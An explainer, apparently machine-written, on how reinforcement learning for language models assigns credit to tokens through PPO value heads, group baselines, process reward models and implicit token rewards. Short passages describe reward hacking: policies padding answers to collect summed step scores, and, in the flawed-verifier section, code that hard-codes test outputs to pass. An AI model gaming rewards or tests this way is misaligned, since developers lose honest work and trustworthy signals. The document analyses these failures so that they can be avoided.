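# Process reward models and implicit token rewards as alternatives to a PPO critic

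## Token-level credit and the three places it can come from

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a grader gives it a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, at first to fit responses to human preferences and later also to improve mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. The language model being trained is the *policy*, which picks the next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. The score for a complete response is the *outcome reward*. It comes either from a *verifier*, a program that checks a final answer or runs tests and returns right or wrong, or from an *outcome reward model*, a separate network that scores whole responses.

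A single grade for a long response gives little information about which parts earned it. This is the *credit assignment* problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, gives about 500 tokens for a solution to an easy maths problem. On the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong school students, the model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens. Agents in one software-repair set-up used about 131,000 tokens over some 64 turns, and the reward in such tasks typically arrives only at the end.

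Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm of early preference training, divides a response's grade among its tokens using a *value head*, or critic, which predicts the final reward from a partial response. A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step of the reasoning. An *implicit token reward* comes from comparing the probabilities that two language models give to the same token. All three feed into the same update rule, the policy gradient.

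### A response as a series of decisions

The prompt is $x$, and the tokens of the response are $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The policy samples each token $y_t$ from its distribution $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)$, where $\theta$ denotes the network's weights and the *prefix* $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$ is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. Appending $y_t$ gives the next prefix. In reinforcement learning terms, the prefix is the state and the token is the action. The usual model, set out for example in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), gives every token a reward $r_t$ of zero except the last, which receives the outcome reward $R$. Later rewards are not discounted. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that a discount is unnecessary because the response always ends.

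The aim is to raise the expected outcome reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R]$. Differentiating that expectation looks awkward, since changing the weights changes which responses turn up. A standard identity, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, turns the derivative back into an average over sampled responses. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the gradient splits into one term per token:

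$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Psi_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The gradient on the right points in the direction that makes token $y_t$ more probable. Assigning credit means choosing the weight $\Psi_t$. Its sign determines whether the update makes the token more or less likely, and its magnitude determines how large the update is.

REINFORCE, the oldest version, sets $\Psi_t = R$ for every token. If the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, a wrong response contributes nothing, and the update raises the probability of every token in a correct one, including any mistakes it recovered from. The gradient estimate is correct on average but noisy, so it needs many samples. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) attributes this noise to the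 reward mixing the effect of one action with the effects of everything before and after it, a problem that worsens as the sequence gets longer.

A better weight compares the token with what the policy would have done anyway. Define the *prefix value* as the expected outcome reward if the policy carries on from a prefix:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t]$$

With a right-or-wrong reward this is the probability of success. The *advantage* of a token is the expected reward after choosing it, minus the prefix value before choosing it. Adding a token to a text involves no chance, so the advantage takes a simple form:

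$$A(s_t, y_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \;\text{ for } t < T, \qquad A(s_T, y_T) = R - V(s_T) \;\text{ on average}$$

A token's advantage is the change it makes to the chance of success. Schulman and colleagues note that weighting by the true advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance. The subtracted $V(s_t)$ is a *baseline*, which reduces noise without changing the average gradient because it does not depend on the token being judged.

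### Estimating the advantage

Nobody has access to the true $V$. PPO trains an approximation $\hat V$ and computes, for each token, the surprise relative to it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

with $\hat V$ set to zero once the response is over. *Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), the method of Schulman and colleagues, adds up the current surprise and the later ones with shrinking weights. Without discounting it reads:

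$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate values cancel and $\hat A_t = R - \hat V(s_t)$. The value estimate is then only a baseline, so an inaccurate one adds noise but no bias. At $\lambda = 0$ only $\delta_t$ remains, so each token's credit is the difference between two neighbouring predictions. This estimate is much less noisy, but it is biased whenever the predictions are wrong.

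Values of $\lambda$ that look close to 1 can behave quite differently on long text, because the weight of the final reward in $\hat A_t$ is $\lambda^{T-t}$. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains with $\lambda = 0.95$, a common choice. A hundred tokens before the end, the final reward then has a weight of about 0.006, and nearly everything else in $\hat A_t$ comes from the value estimates. One remedy is to tie $\lambda$ to the response length $H$ through $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha H)$. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that $\alpha = 0.5$ keeps the final reward's weight at roughly 0.14 even at the first token of a very long response.

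*Critic-free* methods do without $\hat V$. They sample a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and use the group's own rewards as the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) are the main examples:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}, \qquad \hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

Here $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The Dr. GRPO variant skips the division by $\sigma_R$. Suppose one response out of four is right. Standard GRPO gives it an advantage of about $+1.73$ and each wrong response about $-0.58$. Dr. GRPO gives $+0.75$ and $-0.25$, and RLOO gives $+1$ and $-1/3$. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that RLOO's advantages are always $G/(G-1)$ times Dr. GRPO's. If all four responses are right, or all four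 wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal.

Every token in a response receives the same number, whichever formula applies. Wei and colleagues recount that most open-source projects still dropped the critic after DeepSeek-R1 did well with GRPO, because the critic used memory, added complexity and produced value estimates that developers distrusted. Several recent critic-based methods have since revived interest in the critic.

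### A four-step example

In this example, a weak policy solves the equation $3(x-4) = 2x+5$ half the time. The correct answer is $x = 17$. We treat each line of the policy's solution as one decision and assume the value estimates are exact. The probabilities below are invented.

| Step | What the policy writes | Success probability afterwards | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
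| (prompt) | | 0.5 | | |
| 1 | Expands to 3x − 12 = 2x + 5 | 0.75 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| 2 | Concludes that x = 5 − 12 = −7 | 0.125 | −0.75 | −0.625 |
| 3 | States that 3(x − 4) and 2x + 5 are equal at x = −7 | 0.25 | −0.125 | +0.125 |
| 4 | Answers −7 | final reward 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Each entry in the λ = 1 column is the final reward minus the value before the step, so step 1 gets 0 − 0.5 and step 2 gets 0 − 0.75. Each entry in the λ = 0 column is the value after the step minus the value before it, so step 1 gets 0.75 − 0.5 and step 2 gets 0.125 − 0.75. Step 2, which contains the sign error, has the most negative entry in both columns. The entries for steps 1 and 3 differ in sign between the columns.

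The λ = 0 and λ = 1 estimates disagree because of sampling noise. If a quarter of the continuations from the end of step 3 are right, the λ = 1 estimate for step 3 is $1 - 0.125 = +0.875$ in a quarter of the cases and $-0.125$ in the rest. Over many continuations this averages to $+0.125$, which matches the λ = 0 estimate, but a single failed response shows only the negative case. λ = 0 needs just one sample when the values are exact, though more samples would not correct the error from bad values.

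A critic-free method has less information about individual steps. In a large group, about half the responses to this prompt succeed, so without the division by $\sigma_R$ all four steps get an advantage of about $-0.5$. This penalizes the correct expansion in step 1 as much as the sign error.

### Value head, process reward model, implicit token reward

**The value head** is a scalar output on a language model, trained alongside the policy on the outcomes of the policy's own recent responses. Leaving aside any per-token penalties, every prefix of a correct response gets the target 1, every prefix of an incorrect one gets 0, and training minimises the squared error. Since similar prefixes occur in both correct and incorrect responses, the prediction that minimises this error is the probability of success. Ivison and colleagues initialise the value model from a reward model's weights, while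 other implementations use the policy's initial checkpoint. An outcome reward model can have the same architecture, but Lambert distinguishes the two by their targets. An outcome reward model learns from a fixed set of labels, whereas the value head's targets shift as the policy changes. PPO uses the value head's output as a baseline and, when $\lambda < 1$, also as an estimate of the eventual outcome, but never adds it to the reward.

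**A process reward model** is a separate network that developers usually train before reinforcement learning begins. It reads the problem and the solution up to the end of some step and returns a score for that step. With a label $c_k$ of 1 or 0 for step $k$ and a predicted probability $p_k$, the usual loss is cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k \big[c_k \log p_k + (1-c_k)\log(1-p_k)\big]$$

The labels can come from human annotators, from a strong language model acting as judge, or from *rollouts*, where a model completes the solution several times from the step in question and a program counts the completions that reach the correct answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used eight completions per step in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. Their soft label is the fraction that succeed, and their hard label is 1 if any succeeds. During reinforcement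 learning, the step scores act as rewards, so they are part of the quantity the policy is trained to increase. Lambert, for instance, describes a form of GRPO in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that follow.

The meaning of such a score depends on the labels. Step 3 of the example is false, since at $x = -7$ the two sides are −33 and −9, so a model that judges correctness marks it wrong. But writing the claim down prompts the policy to check it, which doubles the chance of recovery from 0.125 to 0.25, so a model that predicts success counts the step as progress. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a PRM, which should evaluate whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which estimates whether the solution will reach the right answer. They note that rollout labels train the PRM on the value model's task. *SCAN* (2025) adds that these labels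 measure the chance of success for the model that writes the completions, which may not be the policy being trained.

Hard labels lose more information because they mark a step correct if at least one of eight completions succeeds. At the success rates in the table, step 2 would be labeled correct about 66 percent of the time despite its sign error, and step 3 about 90 percent of the time. When a step is labeled incorrect, Zhang and colleagues delete all later steps from the training data because they consider the validity of those steps irrelevant. If step 2 were labeled incorrect, step 3 would therefore have no label. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) instead proposes the change in success probability as the reward. Step 3 would earn $+0.125$ if that change were measured under this policy.

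**The implicit token reward** needs no step labels. It compares a trained language model $\pi_\phi$ with a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the checkpoint that training started from:

$$r_\phi(s_t, y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the scale. At $\beta = 0.05$, a token earns about $+0.035$ if the trained model gives it twice the probability that the reference model does, and about $-0.035$ if it gives it half. The sum of these terms over a response is a score for the whole response. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains $\pi_\phi$ so that a logistic function of the sum, $\sigma\big(\sum_t r_\phi(s_t, y_t)\big)$, matches the correctness label for the final answer, again with a cross-entropy loss. It then uses the same terms to score individual tokens or steps,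 and calls the result an *implicit PRM*.

Implicit token rewards are attractive because they avoid the computation needed to collect rollout labels. Yuan and colleagues calculate that ten steps with eight completions each require 80 extra solutions per problem, and in their experiments collecting these labels took 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model. However, outcome labels constrain only the sum of the token rewards. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) identifies a mismatch between training the model on complete responses and using it to score prefixes.

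A log ratio also appears in ordinary PPO, where it is easy to mistake for this reward. Many set-ups subtract $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\big)$ from each token's reward as a penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. An implicit PRM uses its log ratio as a reward instead, and the numerator comes from a model trained to tell right responses from wrong ones rather than from the policy. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) uses this reward in a system named PRIME, which keeps updating the implicit PRM on the policy's latest responses.

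The three sources of token-level credit need different amounts of memory and computation. A value head normally sits on its own full copy of a language model. Shen and colleagues estimate that this roughly doubles memory and computation, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts the saving from removing it at close to half of a run's memory. The table assumes that a verifier grades the answers and that the run has no penalty for drift.

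| Source of credit | Networks in training | Frozen networks |
|---|---|---|
| Value head (PPO) | policy, value model | none |
| Group average alone (GRPO, RLOO) | policy | none |
| Group average with a fixed PRM | policy | PRM |
| Group average with an implicit PRM, as in PRIME | policy, implicit PRM | reference model |

A drift penalty adds a frozen reference model to the first three rows, and a learned grader adds an outcome reward model to any of them. Yuan and colleagues found that with a strong starting model that had already been through preference training, they could rank finished solutions without the reference model and lose little or no accuracy.

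## Why an error in a reward does different damage from an error in a baseline

PPO subtracts the value head's output from the return, whereas scores from process reward models and implicit token rewards are usually added to it. The same network could supply the number in either case. An error in that number means training needs more samples if the number is subtracted, but changes which responses the policy learns to write if it is added.

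### A wrong baseline adds noise

Take a fixed prefix $s$ and any function $b(s)$ that does not depend on the next token $y$. Its contribution to the expected gradient is zero:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[b(s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid s)\big] &= b(s)\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid s)}\\ &= b(s)\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0\end{aligned}$$

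The token probabilities sum to 1 whatever the network's weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Subtracting a baseline $b(s)$ therefore adds no bias to the policy gradient, however inaccurate the baseline is.

Suppose the policy picks between tokens A and B with probability one half each, where A leads to a reward of 1 and B to a reward of 0. With the correct baseline of 0.5, sampling either token raises A's logit (the raw score behind its probability) by 0.25. With a baseline of 5, sampling A lowers its logit by 2, and sampling B raises it by 2.5. The average change is still 0.25, but the standard deviation is now 2.25, so it takes 81 samples for the standard error to fall to the size of the average change.

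An inaccurate value head at $\lambda = 1$ therefore does not bias the policy gradient. Real implementations depart slightly from the proof. PPO clips large changes and reuses each batch for several updates, and GRPO's group average includes the response's own reward, which strictly speaking violates the condition on $b$. Without the division by $\sigma_R$, including it only rescales the expected gradient by a constant, the same factor by which Dr. GRPO and RLOO differ.

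### How λ below 1 lets value errors through

Collecting the terms of the GAE sum shows where each value estimate ends up:

$$\hat A_t = \lambda^{T-t}R \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1}\,\hat V(s_{t+l}) \;-\; \hat V(s_t)$$

The term $-\hat V(s_t)$ is a baseline, so an error in it averages out over many samples. The estimates in the sum belong to later prefixes, which all contain the token $y_t$, so the proof that a baseline adds no bias does not cover them. An error in these estimates gives $y_t$ the wrong credit on average, and more samples do not correct it.

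Suppose one token leads to success 60 percent of the time and another 50 percent, but the value head rates the prefix ending in the first at 0.5 and the prefix ending in the second at 0.7. At $\lambda = 0$, the expected update favors the worse token. At $\lambda = 0.95$, far from the end of the response, the update uses a weighted average of the value head's ratings of later prefixes, with nearly two thirds of the weight on the next 20. A misjudgment that lasts only a few tokens then does little damage, but one that lasts a hundred does almost as much as at $\lambda = 0$.

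Even a uniform error can matter. If the value head overrates every prefix by the same amount, the error cancels between neighboring prefixes but not at the end, where the verifier's reward replaces the inflated estimate. At $\lambda = 0$, this penalizes the policy for stopping but not for continuing.

Regular retraining of the value head limits this bias. The policy chooses the overrated token more often, but half of those responses fail, so minimizing the squared error lowers the estimate from 0.7 towards 0.5. The policy still makes some misdirected updates before the estimate gets there. Retraining does little to correct estimates for prefixes that the policy rarely visits.

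### A step score in the return changes the goal

Adding a step score $p_k$ to the return changes the objective to $\mathbb{E}\big[R + \sum_k p_k\big]$. The scores depend on the tokens the policy generates, so their contribution to the gradient does not average to zero. Even with unlimited samples, the policy would follow the gradient of this objective instead of the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[R]$.

If a PRM gives 0.9 to every step that looks correct, a ten-step answer scores 9 and a three-step answer scores 2.7. Even if a verifier adds 1 for a correct final answer, a wrong ten-step answer still outscores a correct three-step one, 9 to 3.7. This can happen even when the PRM judges every step correctly, because nine sound but pointless steps followed by a wrong one scored at zero would total 8.1. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns of the same effect in tasks outside language modeling,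 where repeated per-step bonuses can favor longer episodes or delayed termination.

Averaging the scores removes the direct reward for length, but a policy can still raise its reward by padding. Three steps scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.7, and adding seven trivial steps at 0.9 raises the average to 0.84. Padding can't raise the minimum score, and developers have tried using the minimum after seeing policies exploit summed scores.

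Implicit token rewards carry the same risk when they enter the return. Their sum differs from one response to the next, so training pushes the policy to raise that sum as well as the verifier's score. "Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards" (PRIME) tests its log-ratio model both as a reward and as a value estimate.

### Paying for progress with a potential

This problem arose in reinforcement learning long before language models. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a bonus for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus repeatedly.

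Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that rules this out. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a *potential*, and pay for each transition the change in it:

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The best policies stay the same for any $\Phi$, and no other form of extra reward that depends only on transitions guarantees this for every task. Bahrpeyma notes that other forms can still be safe when a task has additional known structure.

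A language model's response always ends, so the argument also works without a discount. Write $s_{T+1}$ for the complete response and set its potential to zero. The payments then telescope, each potential cancelling against the next payment:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_1) = -\Phi(x)$$

Every response to the prompt $x$ gets the same total extra reward, so the extra reward cannot change their ranking. Suppose the potential is 0.5 at the prompt, 0.9 after every step of the padded answer except the last, and 0 after the last. The first step then gets 0.4, the next eight get 0, and the last gets −0.9, for a total of −0.5. The three-step answer also gets −0.5, with one middle step instead of eight.

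It is easy to forget that $\Phi$ must be zero on finished responses. If the developer scores the finished response like any other prefix, the rewards add up to that final score minus $\Phi(x)$. Padding that keeps the score constant still adds no reward, but a finished solution that the PRM rates at 0.99 now gets more reward than one it rates at 0.9, whether or not it is right. Bahrpeyma cites a 2017 analysis by Grześ showing that a nonzero terminal potential can change the solution the agent converges to. Developers who learn $\Phi$ have to set it to zero on finished responses explicitly, since a network will not output zero there by itself.

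When step rewards are differences in a potential $\Phi$, the outcome reward and all step rewards from step $t$ onwards add up to $R - \Phi(s_t)$, which is the $\lambda = 1$ advantage with $\Phi$ as the value estimate. Errors in the potential therefore only add noise, as errors in a baseline do, provided that each step receives credit for everything that follows it. But the step rewards then assign credit no more finely than a value head at $\lambda = 1$. Crediting a step with only its own reward removes the later rewards that would have cancelled its errors, which brings back the bias of $\lambda = 0$.

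### When the potential changes during training

Sources disagree about whether the guarantee holds when the potential keeps changing. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) treats the guarantee as intact, relying on a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko. *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes a token-level length predictor as a potential for language models, recommends keeping the predictor fixed because the guarantee no longer applies directly if the predictor changes along with the policy.

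Whether shaping rewards still cancel when the potential changes depends on the timing of the updates. Devlin and Kudenko's shaping reward is $\gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_k(s_t)$, where each potential is the version in use when the agent is in that state. The next shaping reward subtracts the same potential that this one added, so the discounted sum still telescopes. Bahrpeyma shows that the cancellation fails if a program stores old transitions and later recomputes only the $\Phi_{k+1}(s_{t+1})$ term with a newer model. If the potential depends on the learner's own weights, the theorem covers a larger process that includes those weights and does not guarantee invariance in the original task.

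A typical language-model run scores a whole batch with one version of the network and updates the network afterwards. Within a batch, the shaping rewards therefore telescope exactly, and the policy has no incentive to pad its responses. The scores still change between batches, so a value head trained on the shaped rewards has to fit changing targets.

Reward normalization causes a more ordinary failure. *TACO* (2026) trains models that use tools by rewarding the change in a potential, which it measures by probing how well the model would do from each state. Because the probe only approximates the state's value and the signal goes through GRPO's group normalization, *TACO* presents the telescoping proof as an argument for the form of the reward and does not claim an end-to-end guarantee.

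### Can outcome labels replace step labels?

Even a safe form of step reward might be unnecessary if final grades already contain the same information. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) studied this in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* for a fixed dataset of trajectories from an earlier policy. Each trajectory has one label, which is the sum of its hidden per-step rewards. Their method fits a step-reward function by least squares so that its sums match the labels, then fills in the missing step rewards and passes the data to an ordinary algorithm that requires them.

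They assume that the true step-reward function is among the candidates $\mathcal{R}$ that the learner considers. They also need the data to cover what the new policy $\pi$ will do. The coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often $\pi$ reaches a pair and how often the earlier policy did. With $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps, the fitted reward $\hat r$ misjudges the policy's expected return by at most about

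$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Outcome labels are thus no worse than step labels, apart from factors polynomial in $H$. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap in experiments probably comes from the algorithms.

The result is surprising because it seems that a fitted reward could be too high early in a trajectory and too low later, so that the errors cancel in the sum. The proof rules this out using states that many trajectories share. If different beginnings lead to the same state and different endings follow it, an error in one beginning would have to cancel against the error in every one of those endings.

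Text generation has no such shared states, because each prefix contains its entire history and can be reached in only one way. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in their analysis of preference training, that $C$ at the token level is essentially a ratio between the probabilities of whole responses. If the new policy gives every token of some response 1.1 times its old probability, that ratio is about 14,000 after 100 tokens. The amount of data required grows in proportion to the ratio, so the bound still holds but guarantees little for long responses.

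The assumption that labels are sums matters too. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that even for sums, outcome labels unavoidably require a factor of $H$ more trajectories. If a trajectory succeeds only when every step does, some problems need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories. For 20 steps, their bound is at least 262,144 trajectories to bring the expected loss below one eighth. These worst cases resemble a combination lock, where almost every attempt fails and a failure reveals almost nothing. A language model that already solves a problem some of the time is in a much better position.

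Online reinforcement learning has a similar gap between outcome and per-step feedback. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give an efficient algorithm for outcome feedback under coverage and function-class assumptions. They also construct a two-step problem with $d$-dimensional rewards where outcome feedback requires a number of samples exponential in $d$. With per-step feedback, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy.

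### Advantages work as step rewards, success estimates do not

Another result from Jia and colleagues applies directly to PRMs trained on rollouts. The *Q-function* of the policy $\mu$ that writes the continuations is the expected return after taking a given action and then following $\mu$. With a right-or-wrong reward, it is the success probability that soft rollout labels estimate. The *advantage* is the Q-function minus the value function $V^\mu$. They prove that using the advantage of any policy $\mu$ as the step reward preserves the best policy, because every policy's expected total then equals its true expected return minus the expected return of $\mu$, which is constant. In text, the advantages along a response telescope again and add up to $R - V^\mu(x)$.

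Rewarding an agent with the Q-function itself can lead it to the wrong policy. In one counterexample, the agent first moves to state b or state c, then chooses between two actions. The policy $\mu$ moves to b and then always takes the worse action.

| Path | True return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, better action | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b, worse action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c, better action | 2/3 | 7/6 | 2/3 |
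| c, worse action | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Using the Q-values as rewards favors c, which loses the agent a third of the available return. The agent receives 1/2 on arrival at c for what $\mu$ would earn there, then 2/3 for the action itself, so the rewards count the same future return twice. A PRM that gives the probability of success as a reward after every step causes this double counting at each step.

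The guarantee for advantages weakens when a network estimates them. The possible loss grows with the number of steps, the estimation error and a coverage ratio taken over all policies, which can be very large for text. The guarantee that *any* policy $\mu$ will work also applies only to the optimum. If $\mu$ fails from every prefix it sees, its advantages there are all zero, and the policy being trained learns nothing from them. The theory also does not cover noise in policy-gradient training or a policy's tendency to exploit errors in a fixed reward model.

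### A flawed verifier stays flawed

All of these guarantees take the outcome reward as given. Suppose a verifier runs five tests on a program and accepts code that hard-codes the five expected outputs. A value head trained on the verifier's rewards will assign a high value to prefixes that begin such code. Rollout labeling will count the hard-coded completions as successes, and an implicit PRM will learn to favor the tokens that distinguish them. More accurate credit assignment can then make the policy learn to hard-code outputs faster.

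Human step labels could add independent information, since an annotator can reject a step that passes the tests. If developers add scores from these labels to the return, they may offset the verifier's mistake, but the verifier still rewards the hard-coded program, so the result depends on the relative size of the two rewards. If they use the scores as a potential instead, the policy that is best under the flawed verifier remains the best.

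## The PPO value head: how it is trained and how well it tracks progress

PPO's value head is trained to estimate the chance of success from every prefix, using only final grades. Researchers can check its estimates by sampling many continuations from a prefix and counting how many succeed. Since 2024, researchers using this method have found value heads that look accurate overall, but whose estimates distinguish good steps from bad ones little better than chance.

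### One grade becomes hundreds of targets

The value head starts with weights from the policy's initial checkpoint or from a reward model, and training then repeats a cycle. The settings below come from *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), which trained models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems.

1. The policy writes 512 responses, eight for each of 64 problems, and a program grades each one 1 or 0.
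2. The value head scores every prefix of every response, and PPO computes advantages from the scores and grades.
3. Every prefix receives a target. At λ = 1 the target is the response's final grade, so an 800-token response supplies 800 copies of the same number.
4. Both networks make two passes over the batch, 64 responses at a time. The value head reduces its squared error, and the policy follows its clipped gradient.
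5. The program discards the batch, and the updated policy writes a new one.

When λ is below 1, the value head's training target is its old prediction plus the GAE advantage, so the target depends partly on its own estimates for later prefixes.

Identical targets within a response can still teach different values, because each prefix belongs to a different set of responses. Suppose the policy answers the equation from the first section 16 times. Eight responses start with the correct expansion, and six of those succeed. Two of the other eight succeed. The prompt is a prefix of all 16 responses, so its targets average 8/16, or 0.5. The targets for the correct expansion average 6/8, or 0.75. For a given prefix $s$, the derivative of the expected squared error is

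$$\frac{\partial}{\partial V(s)}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V(s)-R)^2 \mid s\big] = 2\big(V(s)-\mathbb{E}[R\mid s]\big)$$

which is zero exactly when the prediction equals the average grade of the responses that pass through $s$.

In a long response, almost every prefix after the first few dozen tokens occurs only once. The value head is therefore trained on a single grade for each of these prefixes and has to estimate the average grade from similar prefixes elsewhere. The grades are very noisy compared with the differences in success probability that matter. Separating a 50 percent chance of success from a 55 percent chance by two standard errors takes about 800 grades for each. A batch of 512 responses has only 512 independent grades, however many tokens it contains. A network can also fit the targets by memorizing each response's grade and predicting it at every position, without learning which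 steps mattered.

*SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) plots a value head's predictions over the course of long solutions. The predictions for correct and incorrect solutions separated only near the end.

### VinePPO: checking the value head against sampled continuations

Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled 256 continuations from each reasoning step, treated the fraction that succeeded as the true value, and compared it with the value head's prediction. The standard error of that fraction is at most about 0.03.

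The researchers' value heads scored well on the usual measure, *explained variance*, which is the share of the variation in true values that the predictions account for. It was between 0.7 and 0.9. On the 7-billion-parameter model, however, the value head often gave high scores to prefixes from which the policy almost never succeeded, and low scores to promising ones. The share of its predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and reached only 65 percent. When the researchers sampled five next steps from the same prefix, the value head picked the best one at close to chance level for most of training.

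These results are compatible, because problems probably differ in difficulty much more than neighboring steps differ in value. Most steps in these solutions barely changed the chance of success. A value head that has learned which problems the policy can solve will explain most of the variance even if it cannot rank steps.

The error also grew as solutions progressed. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the value head partly memorizes early steps, which resemble its training data, and fails to generalize to the more varied later steps.

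Their alternative, VinePPO, drops the value head. At the start of each reasoning step, it samples nine continuations from the current policy and averages their grades to estimate the prefix's value. Every token in a step gets the value after the step minus the value before it. The sampling errors average out to zero, unlike a value head's errors at λ = 0, so VinePPO is unbiased with any number of continuations, and more continuations make it less noisy.

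VinePPO scored higher than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models on both problem sets. Since the VinePPO and PPO runs differed only in how they estimated values, the comparison isolates the effect of better estimates. The cost was slower updates, though fewer of them were necessary:

| | 1.1B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per update, PPO | 80 | 312 |
| Seconds per update, VinePPO | 380 | 583 |
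| Reduction in updates needed to match PPO's best score | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reduction in total time needed to match it | 3.0 times | 1.5 times |

VinePPO also saves the 112 GB of memory that the value network and its optimizer need for a 7B model. But these responses had at most 1,024 tokens. If a policy writes a new step every 50 tokens, nine continuations per step require generating roughly 90,000 extra tokens for a 1,000-token response and 36 million for a 20,000-token one. The number of extra tokens grows with the square of the response length, because a longer response has more steps and each continuation is longer.

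### VC-PPO and VAPO: preparing the value head

Standard PPO failed with longer responses. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. As is common in preference training, they initialized the value head from a reward model and set λ to 0.95. The policy's responses became much shorter soon after training began, and its scores dropped.

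They trace the collapse to the reward model, which had learned to score only complete responses and gave lower scores to shorter prefixes. Its scores therefore rose as a response went on, so most differences between neighboring predictions were positive. GAE added up these differences and gave early tokens too much credit, whether or not the answer was right. The final grade could have corrected this, but at λ = 0.95 it has almost no weight for tokens a hundred positions earlier. A later section covers reward models trained to predict success from every prefix, which are meant to avoid this mismatch.

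Their method, VC-PPO, adds *value pretraining*, which freezes the policy, samples responses from it, and trains the value head on their final grades before reinforcement learning starts. It also uses a separate λ for each network. The value head learns with λ = 1, so the grade reaches every prefix without being scaled down, while the policy keeps a lower λ to reduce noise.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) kept both changes and added five more. One ties the policy's λ to response length, and others change PPO's clipping, the weighting of long responses and the use of correct samples. The scores below are average accuracies on AIME problems. The VC-PPO runs limited the context to 8,000 tokens, so scores are comparable only within a column.

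| | VC-PPO experiments | VAPO experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Full method without value pretraining | | 11 |
| Full method without separate λ | 29.4 | 33 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| Critic-free method | 35.8 (GRPO) | 50 (DAPO, a GRPO variant) |

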